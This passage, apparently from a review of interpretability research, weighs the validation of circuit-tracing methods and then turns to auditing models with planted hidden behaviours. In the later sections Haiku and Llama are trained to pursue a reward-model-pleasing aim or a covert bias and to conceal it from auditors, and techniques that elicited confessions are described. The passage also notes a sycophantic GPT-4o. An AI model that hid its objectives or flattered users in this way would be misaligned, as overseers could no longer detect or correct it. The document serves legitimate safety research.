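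Some of the method's failures are easy to see. When the team asked Haiku to write malware in a request with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The researchers were not surprised, because the CLT had been trained on little text of this kind. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose, so this weakness matters for safety.

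Ameisen and colleagues found other mistakes only because the correct answer was available. For the addition of numbers up to 99, they could run all 10,000 possible problems and see exactly when each feature was active. This revealed numerous errors in the labels they had inferred from ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They ask how much worse such errors must be among dozens of similar refusal features, for which no exhaustive check exists. This is a strong argument for validation, although advocates of scaling can also cite the paper.

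Even in arithmetic, an intervention can look more precise than it is. Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such neat interpretations.

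### One gap closed, another harder to see

The frozen attention patterns caused a more general failure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph showed that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. In multiple-choice questions, the graphs traced the answer B to the letter B but omitted how Haiku identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

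Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of what was missing. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing their activations with those at the current token. The team split this comparison into pairs of features, one from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, certain heads attended to names, and specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku produced common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to tokens with features that marked an answer as correct.

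Advocates of scaling can point to this as an error that researchers found and partly repaired by using the method. But the error was easy to notice, because the graph visibly failed to answer the question. Kamath and colleagues still have no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend to a different token, and their new graphs lose the linear connections through the MLPs, so an explanation may hold only for a single prompt. They also had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to change the answer. They suspect the hydra effect, because when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

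A graph can also look complete but misrepresent how the model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests CLTs on a toy model whose logical steps are known. The CLTs sometimes represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the real pathway. Common penalties for using many features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

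Ameisen and colleagues had seen this risk on a prompt that pairs cities with countries. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT merged them into features at the first layer. Merging makes graphs easier to read but can hide steps that the original model takes. In the Dallas case, this kind of error could make the shortcut from Dallas to Austin look more direct than it is, and suppressing Texas or swapping it for California would not reveal that. The error would not by itself produce a false Texas step.

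Independent checks have begun on smaller models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode worked together to replicate and extend the research. Neuronpedia also lists open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes a separate attempt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which a well-funded outside group could manage. The Haiku results are harder to check because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

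Lindsey and colleagues do not claim that the method is ready for safety audits. They see a very significant chance that it would miss the computation that matters, and say that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Amodei's argument from timing

Amodei published his essay soon after the circuit papers and relied on them. He wrote that researchers could now trace a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts in it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected millions more, so he wanted to automate the search. He also argued that interpretability could be useful without succeeding completely, because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose problems.

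This is a good argument for spending more on interpretability soon, but it does not make any particular circuit more likely to be correct. Its last step also depends on new readings being right often enough to help. A tool that finds more real problems but also gives more false reassurance could leave a company worse informed.

In a footnote to his essay, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers keep out of training so that they can use them to check a model. A model might learn to appear well behaved, but examining its internals would provide independent evidence as long as developers did not train on the results. He therefore advises against optimising production models directly on interpretability readings, or using the readings too often to adjust training during a single production run.

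The comparison explains why he wants the method applied to production models, but developers can score a test set because they know the right answers, and nobody knows the right answers for the circuits in Haiku. His rule also limits how much a company can learn from using the method. A company can check a reading by changing the training in response and seeing whether the problem disappears, but doing this repeatedly will gradually reduce the independence he wants to protect.

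### Geiger's proposal for scaling causal methods

Geiger wants to scale a different kind of method, distributed alignment search, which he recommends in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* for locating a concept inside a model. A researcher states a hypothesis about the model's algorithm and creates examples of what the model should answer if the concept had a different value. With the model's weights fixed, an optimisation procedure then searches for a part of the activations that produces those answers when swapped, so the search is trained on interventions from the start.

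A CLT, by contrast, learns from runs without interventions, so Geiger's objection to SAEs also applies to it. Ameisen and colleagues seem open to the remedy, since they are optimistic about training future replacement models directly for faithfulness.

Geiger's argument for scaling is the most closely tied to causal claims, but the evidence so far comes from small settings. In his HyperDAS project, a second network takes a plain-language description of a concept and selects where to intervene. By his own account, it had succeeded only in a "very toy setting". It also needs someone to name the concept, so it would not have helped in the rhyming case, where the researchers had expected the wrong mechanism. Geiger accepts that SAEs might find a feature nobody has thought of, but he argues that once a researcher can say what a feature should do, training for it directly will produce a better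 one.

Training on interventions can itself produce mistakes, such as the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found with this kind of search. A larger search would have more opportunities to find such directions, and success on the swaps used in training would not rule them out. Geiger's call for benchmarks and criteria fixed in advance is therefore essential to his proposal. He praises Redwood Research, whose researchers had traced the IOI circuit, for having a realistic idea of failure and concluding that interpretability was not a viable way forward for them.

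### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that research must reach the systems people use. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* contrasts those systems with simpler model organisms. Deployed models may send different inputs through different parts of the network, reason over many steps, and operate other software. They are also far larger. Anthropic did its early SAE work in 2023 on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, while the largest current models have more than a trillion parameters, the values set during training.

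Goodfire chose Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of that size. Training an SAE on it required activations for about 3 billion tokens, which ordinary research code would have collected slowly. The engineers instead modified software designed for serving large models to many users. Their version copied activations to storage in the background, without pausing the model, and tracked which token each activation belonged to. It handled 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics processors. Ten machines could finish in six hours, compared with close to a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

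All of the activations came from a single layer. Goodfire trained an SAE on them and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning while it worked on a coding task. This is a real intervention on a very large model, and it shows that models of this size can be studied. But the published account consists of demonstrations. It does not compare steering with prompting or further training, report how often the features had their intended effect, or trace a circuit. Collecting activations from one layer at this speed is an engineering achievement, but it does not establish what the features do.

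If deployed models differ from small ones, as Goodfire claims, results from small models may not carry over to them. That includes the evidence that SAEs and steering are reliable, so a company that moves to larger models for this reason needs to test these methods again there.

### Asking for results outside the laboratory

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it improves decisions outside the field. They think the field lacks evaluation criteria more than methods. They ask researchers to test proposed actions on large models and naturally occurring data. They also criticize much circuit research for still studying a single next-token prediction when people use models to produce long texts. The Dallas case also studies a single next-token prediction, though in a large model.

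Under Orgad and colleagues' demanding checklist, a method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and repeated training runs, and have its intended effect without damaging other abilities. Goodfire's demonstrations meet the requirement for scale but do not show that the other requirements are met. Orgad and colleagues do not reject exploratory research, and they consider small models valuable as controlled test beds. Their paper therefore supports large-scale testing more clearly than it supports moving all effort away from validation.

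Orgad and colleagues also argue that practical use is a higher standard for research, because success suggests that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour and not an artefact of the analysis. This is only partly true, since the earlier results on fact editing suggest that a useful action can rest on a false explanation. Their call for tests across different settings reduces this risk, because a method that works for the wrong reason is more likely to fail when conditions change. To show that the explanation itself is correct, researchers would still need to test, on the same large model, predictions that follow from it but not from rival explanations.

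## 2025–2026: evidence of spurious explanations and the case for validation first

In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported problems more general than the earlier errors, which researchers could hope to fix one method at a time. Standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing, repeated searches returned different circuits for the same behaviour, and the usual score sometimes ranked the worse of two circuits higher. These findings strengthened the case for validation first, because a spurious explanation can look as convincing as a correct one and so is hard to notice in use.

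### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures so many points that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews similar findings about neural networks. It uses "dead salmons" to mean failed null tests, in which the full analysis still produces an explanation, typically of a network with random weights.

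Three of the findings, all from 2025, concern methods at the centre of this dispute. Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and found many explanations that met the usual criteria but contradicted one another, even for random networks. Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction, the approach behind Geiger's distributed alignment search, can produce explanations for random networks in general.

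The finding about causal abstraction is the most troubling, because this approach tests hypotheses by swapping activations, which was supposed to rule out explanations that merely look right. But researchers must decide which activations correspond to each variable in the hypothesis, usually with an automated search. A flexible enough search can find a correspondence that passes the test even when the network does not run the hypothesized algorithm.

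The inputs to a random network are still real sentences, and random layers preserve some of their structure. A feature that responds to French text in such a network may reflect a real difference between the inputs, but it is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise French.

### Four sources of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four sources of error, which need different remedies.

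| Source of error | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, the data sample or the settings | Repeated runs, more data, corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly | Reporting the remaining error, trying another kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More discriminating experiments, a narrower set of candidates |
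| Claim mismatch | Researchers measure one thing and claim another, for instance that a network uses a concept because a probe can detect it | Null tests, more exact claims |

The paper considers non-identifiability the most serious, because more data of the same kind will not remove it. To define it precisely, the paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as "What would the output be if this activation were zero?" The error of an explanation e is

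L(e) = average over all questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. Whether that is so depends on the network, on the questions asked and on which candidates the researchers allow.

For probes and SAEs, the usual problem is that many different explanations fit the same recorded activations. Causal methods also face overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour. In the OR network described earlier, either of two components, A or B, can switch the output on. The usual faithfulness test switches off everything outside the proposed circuit, and A alone, B alone and both together all pass perfectly, so faithfulness cannot identify the mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves both A and B, and because they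 are interchangeable, no general preference for simplicity can choose between them.

Another experiment can tell the candidate circuits apart. Suppose the input is off, so that A, B and the output are all off, and a researcher forces A on. The output comes on, which would not happen if the circuit contained only B, so that candidate is wrong. Forcing B on rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. That leaves the circuit with both components, which is correct.

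More interventions can therefore rule out some explanations, which gives the scaling side some support. But the researcher in this example knew which intervention would distinguish the candidate explanations. In a large network, where a backup may become active only in certain contexts, nobody has a general way to find that intervention. Repeating the same kind of ablation on a bigger model will not help if every rival explanation predicts the same result.

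### A null test step by step

To detect spurious results, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical null test:

1. Choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the result as T observed.
3. Create B comparison networks that keep the architecture but lack the mechanism, for example by drawing new random weights.
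4. Apply the whole method to each comparison network, including any search or training, and record T again.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of comparison networks whose T is at least T observed) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 comparison networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means a network without the mechanism would rarely give such a good result. With 20 comparison networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

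The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 comparison networks. In the first, probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. In the third task, probes on Pythia-160M, a small open model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the comparison networks kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while trained layers raised it slightly and were clearly ahead of the random ones in the final layers.

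If the researchers had compared these probes only with guessing, they might have credited the model with computing information that was already present in its input. The comparison with random networks avoids this mistake but does not show that the information is absent or that the model ignores it.

A null test is only a minimum requirement. A significant result shows that the trained network differs from the comparison networks in some relevant way, but several incompatible explanations could still explain the difference. The choice of comparison also matters, because replacing all the weights tests a different hypothesis from replacing those of a single layer.

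Advocates of scaling cannot easily object that validation takes too much compute. Randomly rotating the activations, shuffling labels and giving one block new weights require no retraining, and the paper estimates that several such tests take at most one run of the model per comparison. Repeating a long circuit search on every comparison network would still take a lot of compute, but companies can already run some of these checks on large models.

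### Circuits that change with the examples

The circuit researchers find can also depend on which prompts they use. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues on EAP-IG, a popular search method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour, the circuits changed markedly. If a circuit describes how the model performs a task, a paraphrase should make little difference, so part of the circuit may reflect the wording.

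Anani and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee against part of this instability. Their procedure repeatedly deletes examples at random from the dataset and runs an existing search method on what remains. Each run votes on every component. A component that wins more than a threshold share τ of the votes goes into the circuit, one that loses by the same margin stays out, and the procedure makes no decision about the rest. If p is the probability of deleting each example, the decisions hold for any dataset that differs by up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where

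r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If a run deletes all r changed examples, which happens with probability p^r, the changes cannot affect it. The changes can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9 and r = 5, the shift is at most about 0.41, so a component with more than 95% of the votes would still have a majority. With six changes it might not, which is why r is 5 here. Because the procedure estimates vote shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

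In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate. For example, a circuit for recognising African crocodiles kept neurons that responded to teeth and dropped unstable ones that responded to birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. On the small transformer with the OR gate, ACDC with a fixed search order would omit the same head every time, so the incomplete circuit would look stable. The guarantee also covers only a few changed examples, but a new group of users might paraphrase every prompt.

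### Many circuits, but how many mechanisms?

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must continue with D. They divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

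The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the team swapped internal activations between bands, the model could use one band's activations in place of another's. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC was choosing among many roughly equivalent sets of connections.

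To check that the tests would have found specialisation if it were present, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and recalling a memorised pair under another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that different components handled the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The main result applies only to connections between whole components, because the team did not test for specialisation among features inside a component.

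In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give reasons not to generalise from this result. They varied the syntax, difficulty or subject matter of four common tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version also worked on another. Among 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a circuit that transfers in only one direction may contain everything the other version needs and more.

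Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and a circuit that matches the full model scores 1. The circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But a search using an equal mixture of both tasks returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Someone looking only at the high scores could have mistaken it for a general mechanism.

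The two papers are compatible, since changing the frequency of words may leave a computation intact while changing the structure of a sentence does not. Both papers conclude that researchers need to test each circuit on the other's examples, because comparing two lists of connections cannot show whether the circuits reflect the same mechanism. Researchers also need to test exactly the connections they found. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

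### When a higher score goes to the worse circuit

Researchers who find several circuits usually choose the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) that this can select the worse of two equally large circuits. They call the cause "context distortion". When researchers replace the signals from outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unusual inputs and may compute differently than they normally do. A circuit could therefore score well because it works well with the artificial inputs rather than because it contains more of the model's mechanism.

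The team tested 14 tasks, four in ordinary language models and ten in models from InterpBench, whose mechanisms are known. To keep search algorithms out of the comparison, the researchers began with a known or previously published circuit and exchanged some of its components for others. They changed between one component and 75% of the circuit, and always kept its size the same. They then measured two things:

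- **Faithfulness:** how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible answers matched the model's on 100 prompts.
- **Held-out agreement:** how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on another 100 prompts. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given year, any later year counted.

A "misranking" is a pair in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower agreement with the model. When the researchers replaced outside signals with activations from other prompts, they found misrankings among the altered circuits in all 14 tasks. The rates were 4.4–7.8% in the ordinary language models and 0.7–16.3% in the InterpBench models. In the task about years, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the researchers used zeros instead, and in the misranked pairs the circuit with the higher faithfulness agreed with the model 26 percentage points less often, on average,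 than the other circuit.

Real search methods produced more misrankings than the artificial edits did. Among circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and two other methods, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2–24.4% of pairs on the four language-model tasks, even with activations from other prompts. A better search cannot solve this problem if the score favours the wrong circuit, and it might even find more circuits that the score rates too highly.

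"Worse" here means only lower agreement, which the researchers measured while still replacing the signals outside the circuit. That measurement is also an intervention, so it does not directly show which circuit contains more of the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures capture different things, since a small change in probability can flip an answer while a large one may not. Some reversals would probably occur without any context distortion, and under the mildest replacement many involved small losses.

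Their last experiment is better evidence about the cause. When they restored some of the intact model's normal signals in 100 persistent misrankings, the ranking reversed in 96. Context distortion therefore contributed to those errors. But the team selected these cases, so 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general.

### Matching claims to evidence

Better experiments do not help if researchers claim more than the results support. Two 2026 papers, both titled *Position*, address this problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and illustrate its levels with a model that refuses harmful requests.

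A probe that predicts refusals is evidence of association, and shows only that a layer contains information about them. An intervention that makes the model refuse more often supports a claim of an effect on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or one that will withstand new attempts to get around it. A counterfactual question concerns a single past case: if the model gave a harmful answer to a particular prompt, what change inside it would have made it refuse?

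Counterfactuals are difficult in medicine because a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, so they can observe some alternative outcomes directly. Counterfactuals about concepts are still difficult, because to find out what a model would have done if it had not recognised that it was being tested, a researcher must remove that recognition and nothing else, and must specify what should stay fixed.

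In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This estimate depended heavily on how the annotators understood verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". The team attributes the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

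In the other paper, from May 2026, Lin and Liu ask researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For activation patching, two such assumptions are that patching does not activate a dormant pathway and that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways. An author would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and how the experiment supports it, list the assumptions in a separate section, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Economists have long followed a similar practice, which has clarified what they disagree about but has not ended their disputes.

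Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a separate section on such assumptions. Eight used a measure such as faithfulness wholly or partly as a substitute for stating them. In a second audit of 30 papers, two people working independently also found no such section. They found that 19 to 26 papers made the substitution, depending on how strictly they applied the criteria.

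The second audit is weaker evidence than it seems because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details of each paper, which would rarely reveal whether the main text contained a particular section. They also agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions in just 57% of cases. The first audit may be too harsh. It lists the original IOI paper as having no test that could have refuted its claims, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test. The recommendation is still sensible because it takes little effort to follow, although Lin and Liu recognise that authors could fill such a section with stock phrases.

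### Shared tasks

Researchers had often tested their methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with two parts, one for comparing methods that find circuits and one for comparing methods that find a particular concept in a model's activations. Both use IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, and for IOI it contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

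The benchmark also scores two meanings of faithfulness separately. One score is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the other is higher for circuits that behave like the model, including components that make its answers worse. Leaving out IOI's negative name movers, for example, can improve a circuit's answers while making it less like GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues measure each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a favourable choice of size doesn't decide the result.

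On the benchmark, gradient-based methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding concepts, while SAE features were no better than single neurons. The SAE result supports Geiger's doubts about SAEs, although he is one of the benchmark's two lead authors. The comparison suits his method, distributed alignment search, in some respects, because researchers name the concept in advance. The result is therefore most relevant when they already know what they want to find.

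Mueller and colleagues consider the clear differences between methods a sign of real progress. But the circuit scores in MIB depend on replacing signals outside the circuit, so the findings of Geng and colleagues call their reliability into question. Ranking methods on a shared leaderboard would not fix any flaw in the scores. One safeguard is that MIB also includes a model with a known IOI circuit, where researchers can check directly whether a method has found the right connections.

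### Can automated agents replicate the findings?

Automation could make replication much less work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one did. The agent could patch activations, inspect what attention heads attended to, and see which words scored highest at an intermediate layer. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

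The agent's explanations often matched, but seldom perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step did about as well. So designing and revising experiments brought no consistent benefit on the usual measure.

This comparison may reflect the measure more than the agent. Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the IOI circuit from memory. To find out how much it relied on memory, the team mixed increasing amounts of shuffled data into the experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled data made up more than about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent used the evidence, but its stable accuracy before that could reflect either memory or an ability to work from noisy data.

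Some disagreements also cast doubt on the published answers. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published label would have lost marks, even though its description may have been better.

As a partial remedy, the team proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. By this measure, the groups of heads that human experts had identified were more coherent than random groups in all five tasks. The agent's groups fell between the two on average but varied from run to run. The measure tests whether heads belong together, not whether the description of their job is correct, so models with known answers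 are still needed. Agents can reduce the effort of replication, but they can also produce doubtful explanations faster than people can check them.

### Which uses need a unique explanation?

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to several general arguments that interpretability is in crisis or cannot succeed. Findings like these could suggest the same conclusions, though Potts does not address these particular results. He notes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. He recommends judging claims one by one instead of dismissing the field. He also argues that studying models' internals has already led to better designs, for instance in how models keep track of word order.

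Potts concedes more on safety, where in August 2025 he felt he had no success story. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He still wants the field to remain creative and chaotic, alongside deeper theoretical work.

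The evidence from random networks and unstable circuits mainly undermines the claim to have found *the* mechanism, and does not refute this position. Someone who believes that each network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, which the usual tests often do not provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests reporting all the explanations that fit. It also exempts exploratory work from its requirements, so even this critique allows doubtful methods for generating hypotheses.

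Practical uses differ in how much uniqueness they need. Joshi and colleagues give three examples:

- **Classification:** a probe that sorts inputs into two groups can work even if the method has mixed several concepts together, as long as a straight boundary still separates the groups.
- **Steering:** the researcher needs to find the group of directions that contains a concept, but not necessarily each direction within it.
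- **Editing knowledge:** changing one fact without disturbing others requires the individual elements.

Having several explanations that fit the evidence is harmless when they agree about everything the user needs to predict. For example, if two circuits both explain why a steering vector reduces flattery, a developer who has tested the vector on new prompts does not need to know which circuit is right.

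Having several explanations that fit the same tests becomes dangerous when they disagree about a situation that researchers have not tested. Suppose either of two pathways can produce deceptive answers, and an analysis finds only one. Disabling it may stop the deception on every test prompt, while the other pathway still produces it on prompts of a different kind. An explanation that included both pathways would have fitted the same tests and warned the developer. Steering and editing have already failed in similar but milder ways. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappeared when the question was paraphrased, and steering vectors whose strength was wrong for unfamiliar inputs. Developers can discover such failures by testing more widely, but for rare or deliberately hidden behaviour they may not know which inputs to test.

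## 2025–2026: test models with planted behaviours and whether results on them carry over

Model organisms are much closer to commercial systems than the small transformers of InterpBench, but their builders know less about them. They know what they trained the model to do, but not which internal steps it uses. In a blind audit, people or programs look for the planted behaviour without knowing what it is. Success shows that a tool led them to the right behaviour, but not that it described the mechanism correctly.

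### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most of these test models start as ordinary chat models, which researchers then fine-tune by continuing training on a smaller set of new examples. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applied two common fine-tuning methods to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and taught it to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

In transcript distillation, the model learns from demonstrations. The team instructed a version of Claude to act as PRISM-4 with a particular flaw, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and collected 3,000 conversations in which the flaw was visible. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally elsewhere, and trained Llama to imitate the assistant's side of all of them. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model instead trains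 on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 supposedly showed the flaw. This training alone makes the model show the flaw when told that it is PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models reveal the flaw, which would make an audit trivial, so the team added a second stage of training. A program tries prompts that might draw a confession, and another language model rewrites the confessions so that they reveal nothing. The model being trained then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. A stronger variant, called KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this stage, document-trained models revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

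### The auditing game of 2025

The exercise that Amodei mentioned in his essay used a test model of this kind. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a goal and four other teams tried to discover it without being told what it was.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and are supposed to imitate human judgement. The first team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe containing chocolate. Haiku learned from documents that reward models really make these errors, and the team then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It went on to exploit others that this training had left out. The behaviours that exploit the 52 errors have nothing in common except the belief that they earn high scores, so the team concluded that the model had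 acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. The team also trained it never to admit this aim.

After a period of open investigation, each auditing team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. Access mattered so much because a small part of the data described the 52 errors, and a team that found those documents had most of the answer.

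The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the SAE features it activated, and found one that responded to the documents about reward models. Anthropic reports that its researchers were at first astonished, because the result seemed to show that SAEs can extract knowledge a model is concealing. But when they ran a control, an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the same sentence found the revealing documents just as well.

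SAEs did better at explaining why the model behaved as it did, for example why it put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for similar text only turns up recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. By switching these on and off, the researchers could establish that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is the kind of causal evidence the field wants, and the auditors could check it against what they knew about the training. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the work does not establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice. Only four teams took part, and there may be no documents that explain a real flaw.

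Supporters of either strategy could cite this episode. The SAE led a researcher to the answer remarkably quickly. But an easy comparison within the same project showed that a plausible and exciting account of why it had worked was wrong, or at least unnecessary.

### A public copy that behaved differently

Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders could not repeat the audit. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the organism on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is easier to run. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The copy exploited errors left out of its DPO training, as the original did, and it almost never confessed.

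The original study had found two ways to get around the model's training against confession. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples contained information about reward-model errors. When it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Both techniques essentially failed on the copy, even though it had the same planted goal and broadly the same history. The two models differed in both base model and training method, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

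The replication team also tried an SAE that other researchers had trained on the unmodified Llama. One feature was active when the modified copy made three of the planted errors: adding needless decimal places, recommending films and urging people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described these errors. That suggests a shared mechanism, but the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original model, and its activity alone shows no more than a probe would. The team does not know whether the feature would have helped in a blind audit, because nobody conducted one.

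### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

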